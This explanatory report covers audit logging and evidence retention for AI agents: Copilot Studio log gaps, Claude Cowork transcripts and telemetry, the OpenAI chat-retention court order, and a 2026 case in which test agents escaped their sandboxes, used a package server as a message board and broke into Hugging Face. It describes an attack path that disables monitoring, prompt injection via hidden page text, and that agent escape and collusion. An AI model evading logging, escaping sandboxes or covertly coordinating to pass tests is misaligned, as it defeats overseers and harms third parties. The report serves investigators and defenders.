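Datadog describes how an attacker could have combined the gaps. An attacker with the right to edit an agent, perhaps through a stolen account, would remove the sign-in requirement, disconnect Application Insights and publish the new version. They would then visit the agent anonymously and ask it for the company's data. The audit log would have no entry for the three changes or the conversation, and Application Insights, which could have recorded the conversation, would be disconnected. Datadog does not report that anyone carried out this attack.

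Suppose the wholesaler's investigators later find that Application Insights has no data for the agent after 3 September. Perhaps nobody used the agent, a technical fault interrupted the monitoring, or someone turned the monitoring off. An audit entry would settle the question by showing who changed the setting and when. The investigators would then know when the gap began and could look for other evidence from that date onwards. Without the entry, they may not realise that anything is missing.

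A security team also loses its chance to catch the attacker early. Companies can set an alert for changes to an agent's monitoring, because there are few innocent reasons to turn it off, but the alert won't go off if the audit entry is never written.

A company may still be able to tell who was using Copilot Studio at the time from sign-in records and other general activity logs. This narrows the search, but the logs do not show which settings each person changed. The company may also be able to read the anonymous conversation if it acts before the deletion job runs, because the transcript in Dataverse does not depend on Application Insights.

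### What an empty log can prove

Customers can plan for gaps that Microsoft has documented, such as the omission of SharePoint answers from Copilot Studio transcripts. A company that knows about this omission can keep another record, restrict which documents the agent may use, or accept the risk. If a leak occurs later, its investigators will know not to expect those answers in the transcript.

The gap in the 2023 email logs was documented too. Microsoft's licence descriptions showed that only the premium product included MailItemsAccessed. Commerce could have known in advance that it would lack this log, although that did not help it in June 2023. Customers can learn about such gaps from documentation, but many will not read it or will not be able to afford the alternative.

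Korman and Datadog found silent faults, in which the software failed to write entries that customers had been led to expect. The danger is that investigators treat the absence of an entry as evidence that nothing happened. A short calculation shows how far this can mislead them. Let p be the probability, before anyone checks the log, that an employee used Copilot to read a certain file. Let f be the probability that the log misses such an access when it does happen. If the log contains no entry, and never contains false ones, the probability that the employee read the file is

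pf / (pf + 1 − p).

Suppose investigators initially see a 20% chance that the employee is guilty, so p is 0.2. If the log is complete, f is 0 and an empty log proves innocence. If the log misses one access in ten, an empty log is still strong evidence of innocence, lowering the probability of guilt to about 2%. But an employee who knows how to avoid the log can bring f close to 1, so an empty log leaves the probability at about 20%. The investigators would assume that f was 0 and wrongly treat the empty log as proof of innocence.

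An entry showing that Copilot read a file is still good evidence that it did. But a company whose log silently omits some accesses can't safely use it to rule out an access, or to tell a regulator that a leak affected only the listed files.

Datadog had originally reported a fifth missing event. In November 2025, Microsoft replied that the software was working as intended and changed the documentation to match. The event was still not logged, but customers could now learn this from the documentation.

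Troubleshooting guides work best for gaps with known causes. When prompts are missing from Purview, Bertram suggests sending a harmless test prompt through Copilot. An administrator then checks whether auditing is on, whether a policy captures the text, whether the investigator has permission to read it, and whether Microsoft documents the gap as normal. For example, Purview does not display prompts and responses from users without an Exchange Online mailbox. If none of the four checks explains the gap, the cause may be a fault.

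A company has to test the log against actions it knows took place to find silent faults, as Datadog did. It also has to repeat the tests, because two of Datadog's events passed in October and failed in November. Even regular tests could have missed the Copilot defect, because only requests worded in a certain way caused it.

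## Claude Cowork: an agent first left out of the audit record, then partly included

Microsoft's customers had reason to expect the audit entries that Korman and Datadog found missing. By contrast, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told business customers from the start that the activity of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, would not appear in their central records. That changed in August 2026, but employers still cannot retrieve transcripts of some sessions.

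A Cowork user connects a folder and describes the result they want, such as a formatted report. The agent then reads and edits files, searches the web, runs code and uses connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. It can also run on a schedule with nobody present. The Decoder describes it as essentially the non-developer version of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Claude Code runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands), a code editor or Anthropic's desktop app.

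### Why an agent on a laptop is hard to log

A chat service is easy to log centrally because the conversation takes place on the provider's servers. Cowork, by contrast, ran on the user's own computer when Anthropic introduced it in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent software in such a local session runs directly on the device, where it manages the conversation and reads and writes files, while shell commands and any code that Claude writes run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the device. This isolation limits the damage that faulty code can do, but it also keeps out the security software that companies install on laptops to watch for suspicious activity.

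Cowork kept its conversation history on the laptop too, where administrators could not export it or apply the company's retention rules. After a leak, an investigator at the wholesaler would have needed the right laptop, with the history still on it, and might not have known at first whose laptop that was.

### No central record before August 2026

In *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, a March 2026 help page for its two business subscriptions, Anthropic stated that audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API did not capture Cowork activity. The Compliance API lets a customer's own programs retrieve account events and conversations. Anthropic told companies that need audit trails for compliance, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". But Cowork was on by default, and the standard control turned it on or off for the whole organisation. A company that had not read the page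 could therefore have been using the agent without a central record of its activity.

Syracuse University disabled the agent for all its users and considered the missing audit coverage its most critical concern, according to the university's *Claude Cowork*.

Anthropic clearly warned its customers, which Microsoft did not do for the Copilot defect. But Anthropic tied the risk to regulated work. The wholesaler's price list is probably not regulated data, so the company could have followed the advice and still had no way to investigate a leak.

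Cowork left its research preview on 9 April, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. For the next four months, the Compliance API did not include its transcripts. If a company learns in December that Cowork leaked a file in May, the company has to rely on the employee's laptop and any telemetry it was collecting at the time.

### How Anthropic records sessions now

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the Compliance API began returning transcripts on 3 August 2026 for Cowork sessions that people start on the web or a phone, which run on Anthropic's servers. On 11 August, it added Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines. Both additions were beta releases for Enterprise plan customers, and Anthropic ended the beta for Cowork and Claude Code on 26 August.

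Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company records a local session as the agent's requests reach the model on its servers, so it did not have to install anything on laptops. Those requests had been reaching Anthropic since January, which means the earlier gap was not technically necessary, at least for the conversation itself.

This method also limits what the transcript can show. Suppose Cowork writes a script that processes 400 invoices and reports only that it has finished. The transcript contains the script and that report, but not the contents of the invoices or which of them the script changed, because that information never went to the model.

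The transcript is detailed for everything that reached the model as text. It contains the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and each tool call with its result. By default, the API cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a result to 10,000 bytes, roughly 10,000 characters of English. A reviewer can ask for up to about a megabyte, and the API marks where it has cut something.

The transcript never includes Claude's reasoning, the system prompt or the descriptions of the tools available to the agent. A placeholder replaces each image or PDF in a local session. Web search results are also replaced by a placeholder, but the search query remains.

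These omissions can remove the evidence of a prompt injection. If an attacker hid instructions in a PDF that the agent passed to the model, the investigator can see that a document was there but has to find the file elsewhere to read it. If the instructions came in search results, the investigator can repeat the search, but the results may have changed. The transcript does include web pages and emails that reached the model as plain text, so it would reveal many attacks like EchoLeak.

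Anthropic's copy is harder to tamper with than a file on a laptop, since neither the employee nor the agent can edit it. But the agent software resends the earlier conversation as it runs, so altered software could insert replies that Claude never gave. Anthropic compares the resent replies with the ones it recorded and marks any it cannot match as unverified. It has no comparable way to check tool results, because the laptop is their only source.

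### Sessions that still leave no transcript

Anthropic's August announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, excluded Claude Code on the web, Claude Code through the Claude Platform (Anthropic's service for developers), and sessions on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By November, Anthropic had added other products, including Claude's add-ins for Microsoft and Google documents, its Chrome extension and its Slack agent, but the original exclusions for Claude Code remained.

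The exclusion of the web version covers every Claude Code session that runs in the cloud, including scheduled ones. A company can therefore retrieve the transcript of a scheduled Cowork task that ran overnight on Anthropic's servers, but not of a similar Claude Code task, though nobody is likely to have watched either one.

A programmer can also take Claude Code out of the record by changing how they sign in. Anthropic records the session if they use their company's Enterprise account, but the Compliance API returns no transcript if they use a Claude Platform API key on the same laptop. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) explains that the platform's records cover events such as new keys and file downloads, but not people's interactions with the model. Many programmers have ordinary reasons to use a key, so a missing session is not in itself suspicious.

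Excluding outside clouds is easier to justify. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring for AI tools, no conversation data reaches Anthropic when a customer runs Cowork through Amazon's or Google's cloud, so Anthropic can't record it. Some companies choose this arrangement to keep their data from Anthropic, and they have to keep their own record.

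Anthropic's pages don't make clear whether Cowork sessions that start in the desktop app but run in the cloud are covered. The list of covered sessions includes cloud sessions that start on the web or a phone, while the architecture overview lists the desktop app as covered without distinguishing sessions by where they run. A company can find out by running a test session of this kind and looking for its transcript.

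The Compliance API must also be turned on before the session, because Anthropic does not fill in earlier activity. Anthropic warns administrators in its training course that nobody can repair the gap later. Customers on the cheaper Team plan cannot get transcripts through the API.

Because of these exclusions, a failed search proves little. Anthropic's system returns the same "not found" response for a local session whether the session never existed, has expired, belongs to another organisation or falls under a zero data retention contract. When the API marks a single message as "not captured", Anthropic may still hold a copy that it cannot release under its policies. An investigator who needs to be certain has to ask Anthropic.

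### One task with content capture off and on

Companies on the Team or Enterprise plan can also collect telemetry from Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends nothing until an administrator enters the address of a collector. After that, current versions of the desktop app send only metadata unless the company turns on content capture through a policy installed on each device. Some older versions send prompts, replies and tool inputs when the company has set no policy, so laptops running different versions may produce different records.

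Suppose the wholesaler's employee gives Cowork the price comparison from the earlier example, using a current version of the app on a laptop. This time the price list is a plain text file, and the agent emails the summary through a connector, a link to an outside service. The table combines the event fields in Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a technical reference from June 2026, with Anthropic's later descriptions. The middle column assumes that the company has turned on capture of prompts, replies and tool details.

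| Step | Telemetry, capture off | Telemetry, capture on | Compliance API transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Time, length, employee's email address and path of the connected folder | Also the full text | Full text |
| Reading the price list | Tool name, success, duration and size of the result | Also the file's path | Text of the file, up to the size limit |
| Opening the competitor's page | Tool name, success, duration and size of the result | Also the web address | Text of the page, if the tool returned it as text |
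| Sending the email | That a connector tool ran, and whether it succeeded | Also the service, the tool, the recipient and the start of the message | Recipient and message, up to the size limit |
| Approval of each action | Whether the employee approved it or a setting allowed it | The same | No field for this |
| Agent's final reply | Number of tokens (word fragments) | Also the text | Full text |

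If hidden text on the competitor's page made the agent email the price list to an outside address, the telemetry with capture off would look almost the same as for the harmless task. All the events share an identifier that links them to the employee's request, so the investigator could tell from the telemetry that one request led to the agent reading a file, visiting a web page and using a connector, but not that the agent sent an email to an outsider.

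With capture on, the investigator would have the outside address and the address of the web page, but probably not the whole message. According to Anthropic's June reference, the telemetry keeps at most 512 characters of any one piece of text in a tool's input and about 4,000 of the whole input, so a price list in the body of an email would break off after a few lines. The telemetry also leaves out what the page contained, so the investigator would need the transcript or the page itself, if it has not changed.

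The two records are more useful together because the transcript shows what the agent read and the telemetry shows whether the employee clicked to approve the email. Both use the same user identifier, so an investigator can match them.

Regardless of the company's policy, Cowork sends only metadata for sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app, scheduled tasks that run in the cloud, and chats that Claude moves into the cloud in organisations that have combined chat with Cowork. Enterprise customers can look for the content in the Compliance API, but Team customers cannot. If a Team customer's scheduled task in the cloud used an email account, for example, the telemetry would not show what the task did with it.

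Anthropic notes that Cowork's telemetry settings do not apply to Claude Code, even when it runs inside the same desktop app, so Claude Code needs a separate setup. Its telemetry stays off until someone turns it on and chooses where to send it.

In the June version, Cowork sent its telemetry events from inside the virtual machine. If a company restricted the machine's network access and forgot to add its own collector to the list of permitted addresses, Cowork silently dropped the events. Cowork now adds the collector automatically, but the laptop still has to be able to reach it. The numbers that put events in order restart when an idle session resumes, so a number that repeats or goes down is not evidence that somebody deleted events.

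### Who can retrieve which record

The audit log is the simplest record to obtain. On the Enterprise plan, an organisation's Owners can export the past 180 days of it. The entries cover events such as sign-ins, file uploads and the creation or deletion of a chat, and they identify the chat by a code, without its title or text. Harmonic Security reported in September 2026 that the export still contained no Cowork events. The wholesaler could see from it that the employee had signed in that morning, but not that an agent had done anything.

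Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, similarly limits what its audit logs cover. According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, the logs record changes to settings and membership but never prompts, agent output or generated code. Customers who want to log those have to use hooks, which are their own programs that run at set points in the agent's work.

A data export contains conversations, but only the Primary Owner, who has the most control over the account, can request one. Anthropic warns that the export leaves out anything a user or a retention rule deleted before the request.

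Retrieving transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions requires a Compliance Access Key. The Primary Owner must first turn on the Compliance API and can then create a key that covers every linked organisation. Other Owners can create keys only for their own organisation. Ordinary administrators cannot see the settings page, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. An administrator of the developer platform can create a different key, but it gives access only to the Activity Feed, a list of events without content. Requesting a transcript with that key returns an error.

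This strictness makes sense because Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data in the transcripts, and one key may give access to the work of every employee who uses Claude. Anthropic records each use of the API, so a customer can check which key read the data and when. Creating the key before an incident helps, because the only person who can turn on the API may be away when the security team needs it.

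### Six years on a laptop, or until someone deletes it

Anthropic keeps the transcript of a local session for six years by default. In the retention rule, R is therefore about 2,190 days, compared with 30 for a Copilot Studio transcript. If an intrusion stayed hidden for 18 months, investigators would still have about four and a half years to retrieve the transcript.

A company can choose a shorter retention period, down to 30 days, and many will for privacy reasons. The setting applies to the whole organisation, so a short period chosen for the personnel department also applies to purchasing. With a 30-day period, a leak noticed on day 45 would be as hard to explain as it was in Copilot Studio. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data keep local transcripts for at most 30 days, although they are among those most likely to need an audit trail.

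A company that discovers a problem cannot save old transcripts by lengthening the retention period, because Anthropic keeps each message for the period that applied when it recorded the message. Shortening the period takes effect immediately, and the API stops returning messages older than the new limit. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises customers to copy whatever they may need into their own archive. H in the retention rule is then the time it takes to export the transcripts.

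Cloud sessions, by contrast, have no default retention period, and a user can delete one at any time. The API then stops listing the session, and nobody can use the API to recover the transcript. An employee who used Cowork on the web to collect documents before leaving for a competitor could delete the session the same afternoon, so R might be a few hours. If the employee had run the same task on a laptop, deleting the local history would not have removed Anthropic's copy.

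On the Enterprise plan, Cowork runs in the cloud only if an Owner allows it. A company that allows it needs a program that continuously exports new cloud transcripts, because a session may no longer be listed by the time someone investigates a complaint.

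## Deletion promises and the court order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A company that failed to export its own transcripts may still find a copy at the AI company, whose servers process every prompt. The AI company's terms determine how long it keeps that copy, and they often promise early deletion. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop deleting conversations, including those its users wanted deleted. The lawsuit was about copyright, but people investigating harm caused by an agent may need the same kind of logs and can run into the same obstacles.

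### How long the companies keep prompts and outputs

OpenAI's retention terms differ by product. The table lists the terms given in the company's statement *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025, updated that October) and shows which products the court order covered.

| Service | How long OpenAI keeps the content | Covered by the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes |
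| ChatGPT Team (later renamed Business) | Each user decides; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days | No |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; customers control any other storage | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Never logged | No |

The API lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. If the wholesaler had built its purchasing agent on the API, OpenAI would have kept its copy of the prompts for 30 days, no longer than a Copilot Studio transcript.

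AI companies have their own reasons to keep prompts for a while. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies look for misuse in layers. Fast filters check prompts and answers as they pass, slower classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures the filters missed. Companies can't do these reviews if they store nothing.

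AI providers may keep flagged material longer. Under the Anthropic terms that Ezell and colleagues consulted in May 2025, the company kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI also makes exceptions to its 30-day limit for legal and security reasons. These exceptions are unlikely to help a company whose agent makes a mistake such as emailing a price list to the wrong person, because the mistake probably doesn't violate any usage policy and so wouldn't cause the session to be kept longer.

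Retention terms can also vary widely within one company. Anthropic now keeps transcripts of local Cowork sessions for six years, compared with a 30-day default in its 2025 terms. An investigator therefore has to check the terms for the exact product and date.

Under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI processes a prompt and returns the answer without logging them. It also keeps no "application state", the stored content that lets a later request continue from an earlier one, so the customer's software has to resend any earlier content the model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these agreements only to customers they approve. The customer can keep its own transcript, but if it doesn't, or deletes it too soon, the AI company has no copy.

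### Why the court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their products and that ChatGPT reproduced articles for users who had not paid for them. Other news publishers brought similar suits. To find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, the publishers wanted its output logs, the stored record of what users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

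In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all of these logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and what law prevented it from keeping them. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

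OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that a sample of the tens of billions of conversations nobody had deleted would be enough. She refused on 16 May and returned to a hypothetical she had raised in January. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. The remaining conversations would then make copying look rarer than it was.

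The size of this error depends on how many conversations users delete and how different those are. Let d be the share of conversations deleted, r the rate of copying in the conversations that remain, and s the rate in the deleted ones. The true rate is

(1 − d)r + ds,

but a sample of the remaining conversations measures only r. Suppose that users deleted a tenth of all conversations, that 6 in 100,000 of the rest contained copied text, and that the rate among the deleted ones was ten times as high. The true rate would be 11.4 in 100,000, nearly twice what the sample showed.

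In its June objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence that users deleted chats to hide what they had done. It also said the theory made no sense for the API, where logs expire on a fixed schedule and customers can't choose which ones to delete. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

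Wang had meanwhile approved a test, proposed by OpenAI, to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the others. The result is blacked out in the public version of a later court filing.

OpenAI had the better argument about the API, at least in this lawsuit. If logs expire regardless of their content, the ones that remain at any time are still a fair sample of recent use. But a sample only helps investigators estimate how often something happens. To find out what one agent did on a particular afternoon, they need the log of that session.

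### What the order saved

The order lasted about four and a half months. OpenAI says its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, although it continued to hold some April to September data because the publishers demanded it. It no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The starting month fits OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule. A chat that a user deleted in mid-April would still have been in OpenAI's systems on 13 May, but one deleted in March would normally have been gone. The order came 503 days after the New York Times filed its complaint. In the retention rule, H was therefore 503 days and R was 30, so nearly everything users deleted between the complaint and the order could no longer be recovered.

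Each side blames the other for the delay. OpenAI says it explained its deletion practices to the newspaper's lawyers in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) argue that OpenAI should have suspended deletion as soon as it was sued, and that the newspaper reminded it of this in January 2024. US courts expect a company to keep relevant evidence once a lawsuit begins, but the parties disagreed about what that meant for billions of chats, and OpenAI's systems continued to delete them until a judge ruled.

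The order also affected many people who had no part in the dispute. According to OpenAI, the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims. A request to intervene in the case over these people's privacy failed on procedural grounds.

The hold never included some of the records that would matter most after an agent incident. The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and API customers with zero data retention had no stored records to preserve. OpenAI described the material it began saving from the covered services as text prompts and outputs, which may leave out images and uploaded files.

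A hold for one lawsuit does not open the records to anyone else. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately, let only a small legal and security team access it, and allowed its use only to meet legal obligations. If the wholesaler's agent had leaked a price list through the API in June 2025, a copy of the prompts might well have been in that store, but the wholesaler could not have obtained it just by asking.

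The parties also dispute whether OpenAI fully complied. OpenAI told the court in June 2025 that it had taken the steps immediately available. The News Plaintiffs say that it went on deleting logs and that its own witness later testified to this. This is one side's account, from a filing that asks for penalties, but Wang said at a February 2026 hearing that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

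### The dispute over 20 million conversations

While the fight over deleted chats continued, the parties negotiated a sample of the chats that OpenAI still had. According to OpenAI, the publishers first wanted 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore could not show whether the deleted chats differed from the retained ones, which was the question behind the preservation order.

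OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company says it offered to search the sample for text from the newspaper's articles and produce only the matches, or to provide statistics on how people had used ChatGPT. It objected that nearly all of the 20 million conversations belonged to people unconnected with the case. A spokesperson for the newspaper told Fox News (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*) that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a protective order would restrict their use.

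Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that both judges rejected the search proposal. Searching would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust the company they were suing to choose the right search terms and report every match, much as the Commerce Department had to rely on Microsoft's account of the 2023 email theft.

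OpenAI delivered the first version in December 2025. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that even this version hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

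The sample had also changed since the parties agreed on it. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They allege the deletions happened while the preservation order was in force. If so, OpenAI should have had copies in its separate store, but it has told the court it cannot restore them. A deletion after 26 September would not have breached that order, although OpenAI would still have had a general duty to keep evidence.

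The publishers say the replacements made the sample less representative, particularly of conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web to answer a question. These conversations matter to the publishers because they show ChatGPT using news articles directly. They also most resemble an agent's work, because the model was acting on text that the user had not written.

Logs can be hard to use even when nobody has deleted them. OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then compresses those it retains for long-term storage. The 20 million logs came from that storage, so the publishers overstate the problem when they call the compressed logs unsearchable. But OpenAI first had to retrieve, decompress and de-identify them, and it estimated that de-identification alone would take three to four weeks. It also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining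 every field in the logs.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, MLex, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The publishers say that OpenAI had collected 78 million of them by June 2023 for its own tests and had already removed personal details. If that is right, the publishers spent months negotiating over a sample without knowing that a larger, ready-to-use set existed. Wang also found that OpenAI's witness on the subject had not been properly prepared to testify, as quoted in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*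 (2026) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases.

### The case for deleting early

Users may have a good claim to deletion regardless of how OpenAI behaved in the lawsuit. Their chats can include household budgets, details of a relative's illness, trade secrets and legally privileged advice. Many people typed these things after OpenAI told them that any conversation they deleted would be gone within 30 days. The court order changed those terms for reasons unrelated to these users.

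Stored conversations can also leak, and OpenAI describes itself as one of the most targeted organisations in the world. If a service handles the same number of sessions each day, extending retention from 30 days to 180 means a single break-in could expose six times as many sessions.

Privacy law has a similar principle, data minimisation, under which an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, on how this applies to storage: "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for." The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit both collection and retention in this way. A company that kept every prompt in case one later proved useful would struggle to show that it needed them all.

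Kriger's remark was aimed at OpenAI, which he thinks would collect less data if it really cared about privacy. He has a point, since OpenAI keeps ordinary consumer chats until the user deletes them. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls had been wiretapped, partly because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. This reasoning may be legally sound, but it offers little reassurance to users who deleted their chats.

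The usual compromise is to keep the records but remove identifying details. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information from such records. Software can easily find names and phone numbers, but a chat about a custody dispute in a small town may identify the writer to any neighbour without containing either. Removing more detail protects people better but leaves less evidence, as the 19 billion redactions showed.

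OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them, though automated systems would still look for serious misuse. If the company offers this encryption for agents, it might comply fully with a legal hold and still preserve only records that investigators could not read without the user's key.

### Keeping logs longer only when something goes wrong

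Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers and deployers store complete logs of an agent's inputs and outputs for a default period, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. They would extend the period when an incident needs investigation, and start with a longer one where the agent's tools or tasks make serious harm more likely. Ezell and colleagues accept that some customers will have zero data retention, but suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could reduce misuse.

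This would be far less intrusive than the May 2025 order. The publishers needed a large sample because they wanted to measure how common something was. After an agent incident, the question is usually about one customer and a few sessions, and an AI company can preserve those logs without preserving anyone else's. OpenAI already lets users attach a conversation's ID when they report a problem, so it can find the matching logs. A hold triggered by such a report could begin within hours, so H would be close to zero.

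The proposal by Ezell and colleagues depends on the length of the default period, which they do not give. If the period were only 30 days, the proposal would not help with a late discovery, such as the leak noticed on day 45.

Their idea of keeping records of riskier uses for longer is the best answer to this. Suppose that 5% of sessions involve an agent that can send email or spend money, and that the AI company keeps those for 180 days and the rest for 30. It would keep a session for 37.5 days on average, so it would store 25% more than if it kept everything for 30 days. Keeping everything for 180 days would mean storing six times as much. Records of the price list leak would still be available on day 45, but those of an intrusion that stayed hidden for 200 days would not. However, sessions with access to email and bank accounts are also among the most private, and they include messages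 from people who never chose to use the agent.

The proposal also does not say whether users could delete a log during the default period. If they could, a dishonest employee could erase the evidence, as with Cowork sessions in the cloud. Otherwise, the AI company would have to stop promising prompt deletion for that kind of use. Telling users this before they start would be fairer than letting a court change the terms afterwards.

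Vetting customers before granting them zero data retention may keep out those who want to hide what they are doing, but a hospital or law firm that passes easily can still fall victim to a prompt injection, and the AI company would have no record of it. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases. AI companies could make zero data retention conditional on customers keeping their own transcripts. That would preserve the evidence without giving the AI company a copy, although the customer would control the record of its own incident.

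The remaining privacy objection is that others might use the logs. The publishers obtained 20 million conversations because OpenAI had them, regardless of why it had kept them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend using monitoring data only to detect and document incidents, but a company's own policy does not bind a court. If an AI company kept logs for 180 days to investigate agents, litigants could demand them in copyright, divorce or employment lawsuits. Preventing that would require legislation restricting the logs' use. Without it, users have good reason to distrust a company's promise to keep their sessions only for safety.

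## The Hugging Face break-in: what outside investigators could reconstruct

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The invitation gave them access to agent transcripts with the raw chain of thought. These records were far more revealing than the sample of OpenAI's logs that the news publishers had needed two years and several court orders to get.

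The agents were taking an internal test, not serving customers, but the investigation still bears on deployed agents because it shows how much outsiders can learn from very full records. A company investigating a Copilot Studio or Cowork agent would usually lack the agent's raw reasoning and might also lack its tool results. The company would probably have even more trouble establishing what the three researchers could not.

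### Nine days to identify the agents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but all could download software packages from the same internal server. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

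Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave messages for each other on the package server, and they exploited flaws in its software to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

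| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the ExploitGym agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
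| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's records contained earlier signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic made the server unavailable, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, brought a rebuilt server online and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response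 did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

Full transcripts did not prevent the attack, because nobody was checking them for this behaviour in real time. OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of coding agents used by its staff, rather than agents in research tests. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its leading models, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a serious flag. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging the system on an attack it already understands.

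### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face began with only the traces the attack left on its own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts picked out the intrusion. The company then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, it had a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, work that it says would usually take days.

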